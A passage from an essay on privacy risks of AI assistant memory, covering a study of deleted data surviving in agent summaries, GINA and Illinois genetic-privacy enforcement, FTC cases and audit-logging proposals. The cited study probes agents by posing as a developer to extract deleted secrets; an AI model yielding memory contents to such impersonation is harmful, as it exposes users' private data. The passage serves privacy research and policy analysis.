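Ruth may decide that deleting a conversation is safer than labeling it, but by then the agent may have copied its contents into a summary.

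Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how often such copies survive. They planted random codes in users' past conversations, for example by having a user say that a private session token was XQ7-VIOLET-3829. The agent stored the original messages, a list of key facts or one-sentence summaries. After deleting a code, the researchers tried to recover it by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer who needed the memory's contents.

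The Forgetting Residue Score is the share of deleted codes that the agent still reveals word for word. This share is calculated separately for original records and summaries, and the score is the higher of the two, so 0 means that the agent revealed none of the codes.

| Method of deletion, Gemma 3 12B | Original messages stored | Key facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 79% | 21% |
| Original text deleted | 0% | 21% |
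| Summaries also rewritten, purged or redacted | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original text made no difference for an agent that stored key facts. GPT-4o-mini still revealed 22% of the codes after the same kind of deletion. Every method that also treated the summaries reduced the score to zero on both models.

That zero is less reassuring for Ruth's secrets than for random codes. The deletion test used only 50 conversations and counted only exact matches. If a summary turned her betting losses into "rebuilding her finances after a difficult winter", the test would find nothing, though a lender might understand what it meant. There is also more reason for a summary to include a father's fatal illness than a random code. Chen and colleagues did not test whether facts survive in caches or in the numerical representations that software uses for search.

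To remove a remembered fact from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, and uploaded files, and disconnect any app that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but leaves the source in place. Claude keeps memory entries even after the user deletes the conversation they came from.

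Software could find these copies itself if it recorded the source of every note. Liu's system already links each stored fact to the conversation it came from, and a delete command could follow the same links forward to every summary. But the command couldn't delete anything from a loan form the lender has already received.

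## Enforcement: who detects a breach and what it costs

Once a lender or an employer has received a fact about Ruth, only a ban on using it protects her. That ban does little unless someone notices a violation and can prove it. GINA's employment rules took effect in November 2009, so enough time has passed to see which violations people notice.

### GINA charges and lawsuits

A worker who believes an employer has violated GINA must first file a formal complaint, called a charge, with the EEOC. The table shows how many charges included a GINA claim in each fiscal year, which ends in September. The figures for 2016 to 2020 come from EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021), those for 2010 and 2023 from EEOC (2025), 2015 from Insurance Journal (2016), and 2022 from the law firm Lathrop GPM.

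| Fiscal year | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GINA charges | 201 | 257 | 238 | 206 | 220 | 209 | 440 | 444 | 361 |

These are small numbers for a law that covers most of the US workforce. In 2023 workers filed 29,160 charges of disability discrimination, about 80 for every GINA charge.

Few GINA charges lead to much money. From 2016 to 2020 the EEOC closed 1,350 of them, and about one in five ended in a settlement, another outcome that favoured the worker, or an EEOC finding that the charge was well founded. Employers paid about $2.8 million in total, or roughly $2,100 per closed charge, and some of that was for other claims in the same charge.

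The EEOC rarely takes employers to court over genetic information. Its *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* lists 1,261 lawsuits over ten years, of which eight included a GINA claim. It filed none in 2025, and none in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to Mondaq. The agency also has fewer lawyers to bring cases, with 159 in its field offices in 2025, down from 210 in 2023. Workers can sue employers themselves, but customers have less power against health insurers because GINA's insurance rules rely on older statutes, most of which don't let individuals sue, as Areheart and Roberts explain.

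### What the cases were about

The EEOC filed its first GINA lawsuit in 2013, against Fabricut, a fabric distributor in Oklahoma. Fabricut had offered a temporary worker a permanent job and sent her for a medical examination, which included a questionnaire about heart disease, cancer and mental disorders in her family. That questionnaire was the basis of the GINA claim. Fabricut then withdrew the offer because it believed she had carpal tunnel syndrome, an issue that fell under disability law rather than GINA. The company paid $50,000 to settle.

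Later cases followed the same pattern. Founders Pavilion, a nursing home, paid $370,000 in 2014, but most of that went to five people with disability or pregnancy claims. The 138 people it had asked about family medical history shared $110,400, or $800 each. In 2023 Dollar General paid $1 million after requiring applicants for warehouse jobs to reveal relatives' cancer, diabetes and heart disease. The EEOC sued on behalf of 498 of these applicants, and of others whom the company had rejected over their own blood pressure or eyesight. Even if the 498 had received all the money, they would have received about $2,000 each on average.

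The largest award was the $2.2 million a jury gave two workers in *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics* (2015). Someone kept defecating in a warehouse Atlas operated near Atlanta, so the company took cheek swabs from the two men to compare their DNA with the evidence. Neither man matched, and Atlas did not punish either of them over the results. The court held that the test violated GINA even though its purpose was to identify a culprit. However, federal law caps compensatory and punitive damages, but not back pay, at $50,000 to $300,000 per worker, depending on the employer's size, so the two could keep at most $600,000 in such damages. For a firm with 200 employees, the cap is $100,000 per worker.

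One settlement did concern use. The EEOC alleged that Factor One Source Pharmacy, which sold expensive haemophilia drugs, recruited people who had the disease or had children with it, pressed them to buy from the company, and fired or laid off those who refused. Factor One paid $515,000 in 2024. The employees could see what was happening because the company had told them what it wanted.

Court decisions show the same imbalance. Areheart and Roberts reviewed 184 federal cases with a GINA claim, decided between November 2009 and June 2018, and found the claim plausible in only 48. None alleged discrimination based on the results of a genetic test, the harm Congress mainly meant to prevent. Claims about requests for family history were generally the most successful. The review could not include disputes that settled before a judge wrote a decision.

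Requests are easier to prove because the applicant witnesses them and the form often survives as evidence. GINA also makes the question itself a violation, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove why the employer made a later decision. A rejected applicant, however, rarely learns the reason or sees who got the job. More than half of the plaintiffs in the 48 cases had lost jobs they already held, and few said an employer had refused to hire them.

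GINA didn't protect some of the information that mattered to plaintiffs' employers. In *Duignan v. City of Chicago* (2017), a worker said her psychosis was a symptom of Huntington's disease. The judge concluded that she was complaining about her diagnosis, not her genetic information. Other courts have protected less than the statute's text seems to require. One rejected a claim over a mother's HIV because the daughter couldn't acquire the virus from her, although the statute doesn't require a genetic risk.

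A review in Jotwell interprets the shortage of cases as a sign that GINA deters employers from looking. That is plausible for written questions, which a legal department can delete. But cases about secret use would be rare whether employers obeyed the ban or broke it without being caught. The review also notes that plaintiffs often lost because they had volunteered the information or couldn't prove that the employer had it. If Ruth's assistant mentions her father in a cover letter, the employer hasn't asked a forbidden question, and she is left with the kind of claim that almost nobody has won.

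### Private lawsuits in Illinois

The Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act lets people sue an employer directly for damages set in advance. These are $2,500 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one, according to Maatman, Zmick and Ryan (2026) in *AbbVie Defeats Genetic Privacy Class Action*. At those rates, Dollar General's questions to 498 people would have cost it about $1.2 million or $7.5 million. People have five years to sue, according to National Law Review, and those outside Illinois can sue if the violation took place mainly in the state.

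These sums make it worthwhile for lawyers to look for violations, and since 2023 they have filed many proposed class actions over family history questions in medical examinations for new staff. Judges have disagreed about how much the law covers. Bloomberg Tax's *Avoid Illinois Genetic Privacy Lawsuits With Training, Consent* describes a broad reading that covers any request for family medical history and a narrow one that covers only information that could show someone's risk of a genetic disease. It also reports an Illinois appeals court's ruling that one of the Act's insurance provisions does not apply to life insurers, so Ruth could not use that provision against the company most interested in her father.

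Many cases got past the first stage. In May 2025, for example, a judge ruled that Hospital Sisters Health System had to face a suit over questions about heart disease, asthma and psychological conditions in applicants' families, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hospital Sisters Health System Must Face Genetic-Privacy Lawsuit* (2025). Employers then won two important rulings in March 2026.

The first, *Henry v. AbbVie*, concerned a contract worker at a drug company. A health care contractor gave him a questionnaire, and he left the section on family history blank. He said that nurses also asked him about his family history aloud. AbbVie argued that the contractor had asked the questions, but the judge said an employer must expressly tell its contractor not to ask. He accepted that a printed warning against giving genetic information excused the questionnaire, but not necessarily the nurses' questions.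 AbbVie won because the Act forbids requests made "as a condition of employment", and the worker got his assignment without answering. Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, welcomed the distinction between requiring an examination and requiring an answer.

Ten days later, another judge refused to let an applicant to United Airlines represent a class. Her suit relied on the wording of a consent form, but her own claim was based on a technician's spoken questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). Written questions are well suited to class actions because one copy of the form is evidence for everyone who received it. An AI interviewer that words its questions differently for each applicant would be harder to challenge in a class action, unless it kept transcripts.

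Other employers have settled. In May 2026, Abbott Laboratories settled a suit over a worker's family history of diabetes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Abbott Labs Settles Illinois Medical History Privacy Lawsuit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Settles Privacy Lawsuit Over Job Application Questions* (2026) reports that Amazon had settled by March with warehouse workers who said it had asked about their families before they started work, and that the workers dropped their suit in June. HR Dive reports that the terms are not public and that Amazon denied the allegations.

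Employers object that these damages far exceed the harm. A company that put one family history question to 10,000 recruits over five years could owe $25 million for negligence or $150 million for recklessness, even if it hired all of them and never read their answers. The objection is partly right, because the total depends on how many people saw the form and not on what happened to them. But small awards would rarely justify a lawsuit, and a company can easily avoid this liability by removing the question. A more serious problem is that fixed damages reward lawyers for finding violations that are easy to count, and do little about an employer that asks nothing but uses what an assistant has revealed.

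### The Federal Trade Commission and intimate data

An Illinois case tests whether the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act (GIPA) covers data shared with advertising companies. A DNA testing company accused of telling Google who had taken its tests argues that the Act protects only the results, according to Law360's *Parties Clash Over Scope Of GIPA In DNA Test-Taker's Suit*. The FTC can act against this kind of sharing whether or not the data is genetic, usually because the company broke a promise to its users.

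In 2023 the FTC brought two such cases. GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had promised not to share health information with advertisers. The FTC alleged that it compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook so it could show them health advertisements. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, allegedly gave Facebook, Snapchat and others its users' email addresses and information from their mental health questionnaires. It paid $7.8 million in refunds, about $10 each to some 800,000 customers. Like the General Motors order, both settlements restrict future sharing.

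In early 2020, Consumer Reports exposed GoodRx, and journalists at Jezebel exposed BetterHelp, by examining the data that the companies' websites or apps sent to advertising firms. That method wouldn't work on an AI provider that matched Ruth's conversations with advertisements on its own servers, because no data about her would leave the company.

The FTC can demand internal records instead. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents that included privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas don't establish that either company misused anyone's conversations. If the FTC does examine how the companies use memory, its ability to prove a violation will depend on what they recorded.

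### The chance of detection and the size of the penalty

Let G be what a company gains from a violation, p the chance that someone catches it and makes it pay, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > G.

The penalty therefore has to exceed G ÷ p. Suppose an employer expects to save $1,000 by rejecting someone at risk of illness. The probabilities below are invented.

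| Violation | Chance of paying | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about family history on a form | 20% | More than $5,000 |
| Rejecting Ruth over a diagnosis in her cover letter | 0.5% | More than $200,000 |

The second figure is twice the federal damages cap for a firm with 200 employees. Illinois's $15,000 would deter a firm from seeking a $1,000 gain only if the chance of paying were above 6.7%. For the $5,000 maximum for an ordinary violation of California's AB 1798, the chance would have to be above 20%.

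Real companies also worry about legal fees and their reputations, and many violations result from carelessness rather than a plan to profit. The formula still shows why secret use is hard to deter with penalties alone. If better evidence raised the chance of paying from 0.5% to 10%, a penalty just over $10,000 would be enough. This would also partly answer the employers' objection, since the law could rely less on very large awards.

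### Evidence an agent could supply

With the labelled memory described for Ruth's loan application, software decides which notes reach the model. That software could also log the time, the purpose of the task, the notes it admitted or blocked, the recipient and the final message. If an insurer later turned out to know about Ruth's father, the log would help show whether her assistant was the source. The log would also have to cover messages between agents, since AgentLeak found that audits of outputs alone miss most runs with a leak. If an assistant pastes its whole memory into every task, the log of what it read would show only that the model had read everything.

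The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and companies that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum is shorter than the time people have to complain. In many US states, a worker has up to 300 days to file a GINA charge, and an Illinois plaintiff has five years.

The reasons lenders give for refusing credit are another source of evidence, and US lenders must already give specific ones. "Too much debt for your income" might be true of Ruth and still leave out the betting payments that decided a close case. If a language model made the decision, the explanation it generates may not describe what produced the refusal. Ruth's assistant could compare the stated reason with the figures it had sent. It might also notice that the lender had approved similar applications from other users, but that would require pooling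 many people's financial records.

If the lender had kept Ruth's application and the version of the model that assessed it, an outside auditor could test whether her betting payments affected the decision by deleting them and rerunning the model many times. This is the memory-swap test applied to a real refusal. It has the same weakness, because the remaining data may still reveal the gambling, but unlike a list of inputs, it provides evidence about whether the model used the information.

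The auditor also needs to know that the lender has handed over the real inputs, not a cleaned-up copy. When it makes the decision, the lender could compute a hash of the input file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and lodge it with an outside body. The file should include a random number so that nobody can work out its contents by hashing likely guesses. A zero-knowledge proof could also show that an approved model produced the decision from that file, without revealing the file to the auditor. For a large language model, generating this proof takes far more computing than making the decision.

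These methods prove what entered a recorded calculation, but not what a loan officer read in another window or what went into a score the lender bought from a broker. To check a purchased score, the auditor may need the broker's records too.

### Logs as a new store of secrets

A log of protected facts is itself vulnerability information, as is a model's written reasoning about what to withhold. The log could also give a thief, a litigant or the provider's own advertising team the most convenient summary of Ruth's life.

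Replacing each fact with a reference number helps only partly, because an insurer that saw "three health notes blocked" would know there was something to find. Encrypting the log with a key that only Ruth holds offers better protection, though she could lose the key or face pressure to hand it over. Deletion is also less certain once records become evidence. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order had nothing to do with those users' conduct, and OpenAI's obligation to keep new conversations lasted until September.

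The objection is weaker for the lender's records. A lender already holds the application, so a precise list of the fields it used in its decision adds little information about Ruth. Most of the logging duty could therefore fall on the company that makes the decision, and the assistant could keep only the recipient, the time and a hash of each message it sent. Ruth could keep the messages themselves.

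The law could then let a court presume that a lender had used a forbidden fact if Ruth showed that the lender had received it and the lender couldn't produce a reliable record of what entered its decision. She would show receipt by producing her copy of the message, and the hash would confirm that nobody had changed it.
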